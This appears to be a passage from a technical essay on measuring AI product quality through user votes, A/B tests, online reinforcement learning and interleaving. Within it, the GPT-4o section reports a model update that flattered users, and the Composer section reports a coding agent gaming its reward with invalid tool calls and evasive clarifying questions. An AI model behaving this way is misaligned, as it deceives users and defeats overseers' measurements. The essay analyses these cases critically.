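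This may partly explain why Copilot Arena's ratings are so close together. The gap between its best and worst models implies that the best would win about 55% of votes against the worst. Under the simple model above, that would happen if about 70% of the people who compared the two responses preferred the best model's. The models may also have been close in quality.

The advantage of being on top can differ between models. In an earlier blog post about the same extension, Arena reported that users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.7% of the time when it was on top and Gemini Flash 85%. On the bottom, they accepted Sonnet 23.4% of the time and Flash 12.8%. Nearly all the evidence about which model was better therefore came from the minority of votes in which users chose the bottom completion. Arena had no explanation for the pattern. A company should record positions as well as randomize them,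 because a single correction for being on top won't describe every model.

When a reward model is trained on such votes, random order keeps it from preferring the wrong text on average, but the votes based on position add noise that shrinks the reward differences it learns. In the example, the true reward gap between the two versions is 0.85, and the model learns a gap of about 0.22.

### Citations that don't support the claim

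Users can also react to parts of a response that look like signs of quality. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on pairs of responses from models that search the web and cite what they find. To see which features went with winning, they added the differences in those features to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)\big).$$

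Here $z$ is a feature such as the number of citations, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly it is associated with votes after controlling for the models' overall strength. Longer responses won more often ($\gamma = 0.33$), and so did responses with more citations ($\gamma = 0.21$).

The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the responses' claims. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each response into claims and compare every claim with the page it cited. Responses with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.29), and so did responses with more irrelevant citations (0.27). On the scale they used, a one-unit lead in either kind raises the win rate from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

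So users apparently gave almost as much credit for a link unrelated to the claim as for one that supported it. The obvious explanation is that few of them opened the links. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, and a response with many irrelevant citations may appeal to users for other reasons, such as covering more of the topic. But whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour links, just as it might learn to favour bullet points.

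Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't remove the effect of citations, because the citations move with the response. The product could hide them during the vote. Miroyan and colleagues did this when they entered a search model in a general chat arena against the same model without search, and the two got about the same number of votes (143 to 156, with 245 ties). But hiding citations also prevents users from using them to check the responses, which is a real benefit. Adjusting for the number of citations has the same drawback, because it discounts good and bad citations alike. Checking each citation against its source distinguishes the good from the bad, but takes a lot of extra computation.

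Adjustment also works poorly when two features nearly always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this using a public dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They calculated which response in each pair should win by weighting truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%. Then they trained reward models on sets of pairs with different levels of correlation between the two qualities. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy barely fell, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A company that tested its reward model only on votes like those it had trained on would miss this larger drop.

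Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs that differ in only one feature. This would be easy for citations. The product could show the same answer with and without its irrelevant links, and any preference would be due to the links.

### Tastes that don't cancel

The biases so far would arise even if all users were alike. Differences between users matter as well when a kind of response suits some users better than others. To allow for this, add an interaction term $h(u,y)$ to the outcome equation:

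$$Y = a(u,x) + q(x,y) + h(u,y).$$

The difference between two responses to the same request becomes

$$[q(x,y_2) - q(x,y_1)] + [h(u,y_2) - h(u,y_1)].$$

The term $h$ remains because it depends on the response, but it isn't an error for the individual user. If a doctor prefers the technical answer, that answer is better for the doctor. The term becomes a problem when the company generalizes from the people who asked to people who didn't.

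Suppose experts gain 10 points from a technical answer to a medical question and novices lose 10, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the questions about drug interactions, and novices write 90% of the questions about headaches. The average benefit of a technical answer is then

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$$

for drug interactions, and −8 for headaches. A reward model that reads only the text will conclude that questions about drug interactions need technical answers, when in fact the need comes from the person asking. It serves the average user well as long as the same people keep asking the same questions. A novice who asks about a drug interaction gets an answer that is 10 points worse than the plain one, and if novices come to write most of the questions about drug interactions, the reward model will be wrong for most of the people who ask them. More votes, random order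 and matched delivery leave this unchanged.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how badly reward models fail in this situation. They used a dataset in which labellers judged which response was more helpful for one set of prompts and which was more harmless for another. The prompts in the two sets differ because people testing for harm write requests that invite harmful responses. The labeller's objective therefore affects both the prompt and the choice of response, as expertise does in the example.

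They controlled the strength of this link with a number $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the labeller's objective. At $\rho = 1$, labellers interested in helpfulness judge only helpfulness prompts, and those interested in harmlessness judge only harmlessness prompts. At $\rho = 0.5$, the labeller's objective is unrelated to the prompt's type. The original dataset has no labels for mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness judgment on an ordinary request for help, so the experiment used synthetic labels from an earlier research project. The results therefore show how reward models behave under this kind of confounding, but they don't measure how often real people would have agreed.

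The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons each, and told all of them the labeller's objective:

- The *base* model takes the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The *multihead* model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then scores it with a separate part of the network for each objective.
- The *adversarial* model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training rewards the first network for making that guess fail, so that it discards clues about the type of prompt and keeps what matters for the choice.

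The table gives their accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%.

| Link between prompt type and objective ($\rho$) | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (none) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 (complete) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At $\rho = 1$, every model scored 64% to 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. Adversarial training did not help there because it had no examples from which to learn which features mattered to a labeller with the other objective. It did slightly worse than the simplest design. Its advantage was largest when the training data included a few mismatched examples.

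The last two rows are the most useful for a company. When one comparison in ten was mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, about half of the gain from removing the link entirely. The base model gained only one point from the same data. A modest amount of *overlap*, meaning that each kind of user judges each kind of request, can therefore provide much of the benefit of removing the link if the reward model makes good use of it.

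Recording user traits is necessary but not sufficient, since all three models were given the objective and still failed without overlap. A company can't easily create overlap, because users write their own requests. It could show side-by-side prompts more often for unusual combinations, such as a novice with a specialist's question. It could also ask users why they chose a response, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose. But such reasons can't always be taken literally, since some voters on compar:IA called a text incorrect because it appeared too quickly.

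None of this removes bias from traits that the company doesn't record. In the experiment, the researchers knew each labeller's objective exactly, but no company with a real product knows this.

### Who votes

Most users don't vote when given the chance. Visitors to compar:IA cast a final vote in 36% of conversations, and Search Arena collected about one vote for every two conversations. Even a fair comparison therefore reflects only the preferences of the users who voted, which may differ from those of the users who didn't.

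Suppose a product has 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices, and that 60% of experts and 30% of novices prefer version A. If every user voted, A would lose with 45%. But only 20% of the experts and 5% of the novices vote. The company receives 200 expert votes, including 120 for A, and 50 novice votes, including 15 for A. A therefore wins with 135 of 250 votes, or 54%.

The usual remedy is to weight each vote by the inverse of the voter's chance of voting. An expert's vote counts 5 times and a novice's counts 20 times, which gives

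$$\frac{120 \times 5 + 15 \times 20}{200 \times 5 + 50 \times 20} = \frac{900}{2{,}000} = 45\%.$$

Weighting the votes gives the correct answer but makes it less precise, because a few novices now have half the total weight. The 250 votes are only about as informative as 160 equally weighted ones.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses this method for the short surveys in its video feed. One model predicts whether a user who sees a survey will answer it, largely from how often that user has answered before. A second model predicts what the user will say about a video, and is trained with more weight on answers from people who rarely respond. The weighting improved predictions most for those people. In the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, the probability that the model correctly ranked a disliked video as more likely to be disliked than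 another one rose from 0.71 to 0.86. In live tests, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%.

However, Yu and colleagues could measure accuracy only on answered surveys, so the figures don't measure how well the predictions fit people who never respond. Weighting assumes that, among users with the same recorded traits, those who vote have the same preferences as those who don't. If the novices who vote are mostly those annoyed with version A, giving their votes four times the weight of an expert's will make the error worse. Requiring everyone to vote would make weights unnecessary, but people who don't care may then pick at random.

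The response itself can also affect whether anyone reacts, which is a serious problem for single responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a good reply in casual conversation, so the absence of a copy doesn't mean dislike. If users copy 20% of some kind of response, they may have liked 40% and copied half of those, or liked 25% and copied 80% of those. The method uses separate models to estimate liking and the tendency to react, and it is unbiased if those estimates are right. They tested it on ordinary preference data from which they had artificially removed reactions, so its performance when real users don't react is unknown.

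Side-by-side votes are less exposed to this, because a user who skips the question withholds a reaction to both responses. But an odd-looking response can still prompt votes from people who would otherwise have skipped. In the compar:IA conversations where only one answer was eligible for the random draw, users cast a decisive vote after 32.2% of replays and 29.0% of fresh answers. The eligible answer won 20.6% of those votes when it was a replay and 51.7% when it was fresh.

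Some of that gap might come from extra voters. About 10% of the votes after a replay (3.2 out of 32.2) could belong to people who would not have voted after a fresh answer. Nobody can tell which votes those were, so Chen and colleagues calculated the two extremes. If all the extra votes were wins for the replay, it would have won about 12% without them. If they were all losses, it would have won about 23%. The penalty therefore lies between 28.9 and 39.6 points in these conversations, or between 20.3 and 52.4 with sampling error included. Changes in who voted can't account for the whole penalty if, as the calculation assumes, a replay never makes some visitors more likely to vote and others less likely.

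## Random assignment of one response per request

In an A/B test, the company randomly picks the version that answers and compares what users do next, so nobody has to vote. The test also counts people who would have skipped a side-by-side prompt, because they still finish their tasks or give up on them. The result is less precise than that of a side-by-side comparison, because differences between users don't cancel out and so add noise.

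### From a draw to an estimate

The company first chooses whether to randomly assign users, conversations or single requests to versions. The product sometimes limits this choice. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) points out that business customers under one contract must all have the same features, so the company has to assign the whole account to one version. A web service that can't recognise returning users may have to assign single requests.

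Software then makes the draw. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes a trial of a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. On most sites, the draw gave a visitor no chatbot, Javo, or a rival model behind the same interface. The software combined the visitor's ID with some text specific to the site and put the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that visitor. Returning visitors therefore got the same version each time. (Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo.)

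The company also has to log the draw and keep every user in the assigned group, including those who never open the chat or whose response fails to load. Suppose one version is slow, and impatient users leave before their data reach the log. The remaining users in that group are then more patient than those in the other, which biases the comparison. Unequal group sizes can reveal this problem. If an even draw produces groups of 50,000 and 49,000, something is probably wrong, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 2 tests in 1,000.

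Finally, the company measures the outcome $Y$ in both groups and takes the difference in means:

$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_B - \bar Y_A, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent observations in a group and $s^2$ is the variance of their outcomes. In the notation of the first section, $\hat\tau$ includes the difference in response quality $q$ that the company wants to measure, plus any chance difference between the groups in the user term $a$. The standard error (SE) measures how far chance typically moves the estimate.

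*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes this procedure for the code suggestions that Copilot makes while a programmer types. For each experiment, Microsoft drew a small random sample of users and divided it equally between the versions. Most tests ran for at least a week to cover both weekdays and weekends. In one test, Microsoft changed only the model, and users dismissed 12% more suggestions. In another, it also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, and dismissals fell by 10%. An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the groups, so a company has to keep the interface the same to measure the effect of the model alone.

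### How many users a test needs

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of observations per group when the outcome is success or failure:

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the average success rate of the two versions and $\delta$ is the difference the company wants to be able to detect. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 51%, a company needs

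$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.505 \times 0.495 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

observations per group. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many.

The formula assumes independent observations, but requests from one user tend to succeed or fail together. If each user makes $m$ requests and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is $\rho$, assignment by user multiplies the required number by

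$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The company then needs about 114,000 requests per group, from 5,700 users instead of 2,000. Even a correlation this small means that individual users' success rates typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points.

Collecting more requests from each user helps little. With 100 requests per user, the test still needs 4,300 users per group, and it needs at least 3,900 however many requests each user makes. Zhou and colleagues at Apple report that one test needed four weeks, whereas the standard formula gave an estimate of one week.

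Ignoring the correlation when analysing the results is worse than ignoring it when planning the test. In the example, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of 1.7, and about a quarter of tests between two identical versions would find a "significant" difference. If all users make the same number of requests, the company can avoid this by treating each user's average outcome as one observation. If the numbers vary, analysts usually use the delta method or cluster-robust standard errors. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) showed that these two methods are equivalent.

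The version can also change how many requests people make, as in Li's example of good first drafts that attract harder requests. Zhou and colleagues' sample-size method assumes that this doesn't happen. If it does, they suggest counting successes per user instead of per request.

Testing many outcomes also creates false alarms. Microsoft tested 24 candidate models and reported 12 outcomes for each experiment. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 12 independent outcomes with no real effects have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The 10% fall in dismissals had a p-value of 0.045, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in 4.5% of tests. That meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one of 0.004 that corrects for testing 12 outcomes. The estimate probably also exaggerates the effect, because Microsoft used the same experiment to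 choose the model.

### Assigning requests instead of users

If the company randomly assigns each request separately, most users contribute to both groups. Experts and novices are then split much more evenly between the groups, and the example needs only the original 39,000 requests per group. About 3,900 users could supply the requests for both groups, compared with 11,400 under assignment by user.

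This saving depends on requests not affecting each other. In a chatbot or coding assistant they often do, because the model's earlier answers, stored memory and changes to files become part of the next context. Suppose version B's code is 4 percentage points more likely to work than version A's, but so messy that the user's next request is 6 points less likely to succeed, whichever version handles it. Moving every user from A to B would lower the success rate by 2 points. But in a test that randomly assigns each request to a version, half of the requests in each group follow an answer from B, so the messy code lowers both groups' success rates equally. The test would show B ahead by 4 points, and the company would release it even though it is worse overall.

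The company can detect this problem from its log of random draws. Requests that follow an answer from B succeed 6 points less often than those that follow an answer from A, and the version that gave the earlier answer was chosen at random. Slower effects, such as a memory that fills up over weeks, are harder to find this way because nearly every user has received a mix of answers from both versions.

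Assignment by conversation is a compromise. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used it to test versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with 15,000 users. Each new conversation got a version at random and kept it if the user returned to it later. A user could get different versions in different conversations, so one version could still work on code written by another, but most users had only one session. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 8% higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on six of the seven coding benchmarks the researchers checked.

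The unit of assignment also limits which outcomes a company can study. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that this unit can't be finer than the unit of the outcome. A company that assigns a version to each request separately can't measure how one version affects whether users return next month, because each user gets responses from both versions.

### Using each user as a baseline

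A company can randomly assign users and still remove much of the noise caused by differences between them. The simplest way is to adjust for each user's results before the test. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (Guo and Deng, 2015) shows that this reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between a user's results before and during the test. At Microsoft, the adjustment cut the variance in the number of search queries per user by 40 to 50%.

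The saving in the running example is similar. A correlation of 0.1 between single requests implies a correlation of about 0.69 between a user's success rates in two weeks of 20 requests each, because averaging removes much of the random variation. Adjusting for one week of earlier data reduces the variance by 48%, so the test needs about 3,000 users per group instead of 5,700. The versions can't bias the adjustment, because the earlier data were collected before the random assignment. The adjustment doesn't help with new users, who have no earlier data.

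In a *crossover design*, half of the users get version A for a week and then version B, and the other half get them in the opposite order. Each user then serves as their own comparison. If the weekly results are equally variable, Guo and Deng's formulas give a variance that is

$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

times that of an ordinary test of the same length. With $r = 0.69$, this is about 0.18. A two-week test would need only about 880 users per group, compared with 4,800 if everyone kept the same version.

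But the crossover brings back *carryover*, in which the version from the first week affects results in the second. Medical researchers often leave a *washout period* between treatments, long enough for a drug to leave the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reports that many software-engineering papers don't acknowledge the threat of carryover. A washout period would do little for a coding assistant, since the code it wrote and the habits its users formed would remain a week later. A crossover therefore makes more sense for a change in formatting than for a new memory feature.

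Guo and Deng also describe a version with four groups, which get AA, AB, BA and BB over the two weeks. To check for carryover, the company compares the AA and BA groups in the second week, when both have version A. Any difference beyond chance comes from the version they had in the first week.

Predictions can also reduce noise when few users give feedback. OpenHands asked users to rate each piece of work from one to five stars, but only about 5% of sessions got a rating. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings, and used the sessions with real ratings to correct its errors. They report that this made confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was −4% to 12% without the predictions and 2% to 8% with them.

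That improvement looks too large. The predictions correlated with real ratings at only 0.29, which should narrow the intervals by about 4% under the standard formula for this method. The researchers may have trained the model on some of the same ratings they later used to correct it, which would make its errors look smaller than they are. The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but users sent noticeably more messages in the rated ones.

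### Outcomes that arrive later

Random assignment is especially useful for measuring delayed outcomes, such as whether code still works a week later. In a side-by-side comparison, the user reads both responses and may fix the chosen code with an idea from the rejected one. If the code works a week later, the company can't tell which response was responsible. With random assignment, the user sees only one response, so the alternative can't have influenced the result.

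The unit of randomization affects how precisely the company can attribute an outcome. A user who has had version B for a week may have received 20 responses from it. If that user comes back more often than similar users with version A, the company can credit B as a whole but not any one response. If it randomizes by request, it can credit a single response, but only for an outcome tied to that response, such as whether the user keeps a particular edit.

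Microsoft counts the characters that users accept and haven't reverted after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes, which catches suggestions that look right at first but turn out to be wrong. The main outcome in Tannenbaum's trial was revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended. A chatbot that pushed people to buy things they later returned would score badly on this measure. Javo raised net revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9%).

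That estimate includes visitors who never opened the chat. For the comparison with the rival model, Tannenbaum counted only visitors who sent a message, and found that Javo's visitors were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a sales lead. Dropping people after random assignment is usually a mistake, but here the two chatbots looked identical until the first message, so the model couldn't have affected who sent one.

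The company has to count users' departures during the test as an outcome. If version B drives novices away in the first week, its success rate in the second week will rise because mostly experts remain.

Waiting also slows tests. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that Airbnb's users generally travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking. The company's A/B tests take weeks, which is one reason it also uses interleaving, which is about 50 times as sensitive. Another option is to combine a small experiment with a much larger log of ordinary use.

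### The GPT-4o update that won its A/B test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the decision from interviews with employees. OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidates for the update on some of its users. Users preferred the responses from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing it within days, after complaints about absurd flattery.

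OpenAI hasn't published how it assigned users to the candidates. If it assigned them randomly, there is no reason to doubt that HH made users happier with the responses and more likely to return, because random assignment would rule out the possibility that HH had simply been given to friendlier users. The test still couldn't establish that responses people like are good for them.

The A/B tests were also a weak check on the training because they measured thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal for this update. A model trained to get approval will tend to score well on approval, whether or not it has become more helpful. The company later wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

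OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily. A longer test might not have helped. Daily return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favoured HH. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it makes frequent use a poor measure of benefit. Some users also remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, some remaining users objected, partly because they found its successor cold, according to Fortune (2026).

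Average outcomes can also hide rare harms. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A test group of 5,700 people would include about four such users, too few to affect any average. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users per group, which is easy for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But in early 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It could have added either measure to the same A/B test without changing how it assigned users.

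OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even if the A/B results look good. Microsoft's experience with Copilot supports that policy. Its staff noticed during internal testing that a model was inserting code a few lines away from where it belonged, an error that the A/B tests had missed.

### Real-time training on single reactions

Cursor uses reactions to single responses to train its models as well as to test them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the method for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. The new model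 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total and rejected far fewer.

User-level confounding is a risk here too, but the model's own randomness helps. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ in context $x$. After each response, training multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the direction of change that would make that response more likely. The user term $a$ contributes on average

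$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, a(u,x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = a(u,x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. An expert's easy success is as likely to follow one response as another, given their probabilities, so over many responses it doesn't push the model in any direction. It does add noise, so training needs a lot of data.

The cancellation requires responses from the version being trained. Cursor therefore has to deploy each new version to users before it can collect data for the next step. For Tab, this takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor uses a similar approach for Composer, its coding agent.

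Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time. They don't report the unit of assignment, the number of users, the length of the tests or any confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how certain these improvements are. The shorter wait may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

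The A/B tests presumably assigned versions at random, and in the training data, the response the model gives depends partly on chance. But Cursor doesn't describe assigning the successive training versions at random, and a version released at noon gets different users from one released in the evening. A rise in rewards from one version to the next could therefore reflect a change in who is using the model. A fair comparison would run the versions at the same time and assign users to them at random.

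Composer also exploited two loopholes in its reward during training. The first was that Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one for reading files. A discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding them was the same mistake as dropping users from an A/B test when their response fails to load. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

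The other loophole was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Random assignment can miss this behaviour. Suppose one version edits code for all 100 requests, and 80 of its edits last. Another edits code for only the 60 easiest requests and asks questions on the rest, and 54 of its edits last. The second version has a higher share of edits that last, 90% rather than 80%, but gives users 26 fewer lasting edits. In an A/B test, it would therefore score better per edit and worse per request. Cursor doesn't say whether its 2.28% is per edit or per request.

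The speed of the loop also limits which outcomes it can use. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But a new version can come out as often as every five hours, so a result that arrives a week later, such as a bug in code that seemed fine, could reflect a response from a model more than 30 versions older than the one in training.

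## Interleaving two systems in one output

Interleaving lets the same user choose between two systems, as a side-by-side prompt does, but like an A/B test it relies on what users do anyway and doesn't ask them to vote. Engineers developed it for search engines, where the user sees a single list merged from two rankings and each click counts for the system that supplied the item. Online shops can count purchases instead of clicks. Amazon's *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports 75 large experiments on shopping searches.

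Any such test needs one rule for merging the lists and another for assigning credit, and some plausible rules give the wrong answer.

### Three ways to merge two rankings

In *balanced interleaving*, a single coin toss decides which system goes first. The systems then take turns adding their next item, and a system skips its turn if that item is already on the list. Rules for crediting clicks vary. A simple one credits each click to the system that ranked the item higher, or to neither if both ranked it in the same place.

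Balanced interleaving can favour one system even if users click at random. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two nearly identical rankings. System A ranks four items a, b, c, d. System B adds a new item, x, in second place, so its ranking is a, x, b, c. The merged list is a, b, x, c, d if A goes first, and a, x, b, c, d if B does. Both systems rank a first, so a click on it counts for neither. A click on x counts for B. A click on b, c or d counts for A, because adding x pushed b and c down one place in B's ranking and d off the end. A random click is therefore three times as likely to count for A as for B.

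The same thing happens whenever a system promotes one item, because every item it passes moves down. Balanced interleaving picked the wrong winner in 3 of 10 live experiments at Amazon. Bi and colleagues corrected this by dividing each system's credit by its share of the items that could earn credit. In the example, this divides A's credit by 3/4 and B's by 1/4. If every item has the same chance $p$ of a click, A gets $3p \div \tfrac{3}{4} = 4p$ and B gets $p \div \tfrac{1}{4} = 4p$.

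*Team-draft interleaving* avoids the bias by merging the lists the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which system picks first, and each system adds its highest-ranked item that isn't on the merged list yet. A click counts for the system that picked the item. Both systems make the same number of picks and are equally likely to go first, so random clicks favour neither.

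But team draft can miss a real difference. Suppose system A ranks three items a, b, c, while system B ranks them b, c, a, and users only want c. B is better for them because it puts c second instead of third. In the first round, A picks a and B picks b, whichever goes first. Now c is the next item for both systems, and the coin decides which one adds it. The expected result is a tie, however many users click on c.

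*Probabilistic interleaving* can detect this difference because it lets a system pick any of its items, though it rarely picks low-ranked ones. The software fills each place on the list by choosing one of the two systems at random and drawing an item from it. With the settings in *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020), a system with three items to choose from picks its first about 93% of the time, its second 6% and its third 1%. After a click, the software calculates how likely each system was to have picked that item at that point, and splits the credit accordingly. If the merged list is b, c, a, B gets nearly all the credit for a click on c, because A would almost always have picked a before c. Averaged over all possible lists, B gets about 60% of the credit for clicks on c.

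The drawback of probabilistic interleaving is that users sometimes see a ranking that neither system would have produced. In this example, c comes first in 3.5% of the merged lists, although neither system ranks it first. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2017), in *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees*, consider this a serious obstacle to using the method in a real product. They propose that a merged list should never place an item above the highest rank any system gave it. Team draft meets this condition, but probabilistic interleaving doesn't.

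An interleaving method that favors neither system when clicks are random can still pick the wrong winner when clicks are informative. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* proves that probabilistic interleaving can give a biased estimate of the difference between the click rates the two systems would have if each were used alone.

### Competitive pairs at Airbnb

Airbnb uses a variant of team draft in which credit depends on direct comparisons between two listings. For each search, one coin toss decides whether the current ranker (the control) or the new one (the treatment) goes first. In every turn, the software takes the next available listing from each ranker. If the two differ, they form a *competitive pair* and both go on the list, in the order set by the coin toss. If they are the same, the listing goes on the list once and belongs to neither ranker.

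Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which the control ranks five listings a, b, c, d, e and the treatment ranks them b, c, a, f, g. If the control goes first, the merge runs like this:

| Turn | Control's next listing | Treatment's next listing | Added to the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a (control), b (treatment) |
| 2 | c, since b is taken | c | c (neither) |
| 3 | d | f, since a is taken | d (control), f (treatment) |

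The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. If the treatment had gone first, the guest would have seen b, a, c, f, d. Each system is equally likely to get the higher position in a pair, so position bias cancels on average.

A booking of c counts for neither ranker, even though the treatment ranked it one place higher. An ordinary team draft would have given c to whichever side picked first, which adds noise without favouring either ranker. Airbnb's rule removes that noise but still can't detect the difference in c's rank. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving a listing by one place hardly matters. Their evidence is that a related method's results matched A/B tests slightly better when it treated listings within two places of each other as tied (a correlation of 0.66) than when it allowed only one place (0.64). With 30 experiments, that difference could easily be due to chance.

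A guest may see a listing several times before booking it, and Airbnb gives credit for every search in which it appeared during the experiment. Suppose a guest books a listing that the treatment supplied in three searches and the control in one. The guest's wins are 3 for the treatment and 1 for the control, so the guest counts once as preferring the treatment. If $N_T$ users prefer the treatment, $N_C$ prefer the control, and $N$ users take part, the preference score is

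$$\frac{N_T - N_C}{N}.$$

For example, if 98,000 users take part, 2,548 of them prefer the treatment, 2,352 prefer the control and the rest book nothing, the score is 0.002. If the two rankers were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 tests. Counting each user once keeps a few heavy users from deciding the result.

### Why interleaving needs fewer users

Part of the advantage comes from the cancellation described in the first section, since both systems face the same users and the same searches.

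*Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (Iizuka, Morita and Kato, 2023) identifies another source in people's tendency to stop looking once they find what they want. In its model, a user clicks any relevant item they look at. When a user finds a relevant item from the better system and leaves, the worse system's items further down can no longer be clicked. The better system therefore takes clicks that the worse one would have received if shown alone.

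Suppose each item from system A has a 60% chance of being relevant and each item from system B a 50% chance. Users see six items, read from the top, click the first relevant one and leave. In an A/B test, the share of users who find something is

$$1 - 0.4^6 = 99.6\% \text{ with A}, \qquad 1 - 0.5^6 = 98.4\% \text{ with B}.$$

The systems look almost equally good because nearly every user finds something to click. When the two are interleaved, with three items from each and a random order within each pair, A gets a click from 55.8% of users and B from 43.4%, so the gap grows from 1.2 points to 12.4. Clicks in the merged list are also more variable, but interleaving still needs less than a quarter as many users to detect the difference.

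If users instead read all six items and clicked every relevant one, interleaving and A/B testing would need exactly the same number of users. Iizuka and colleagues prove this for any case in which the chance of looking at an item doesn't depend on relevance. Simulations on nine public search datasets fit the theory. Interleaving made fewer errors than A/B testing when simulated users left after finding something relevant, and there was little or no difference when they read everything.

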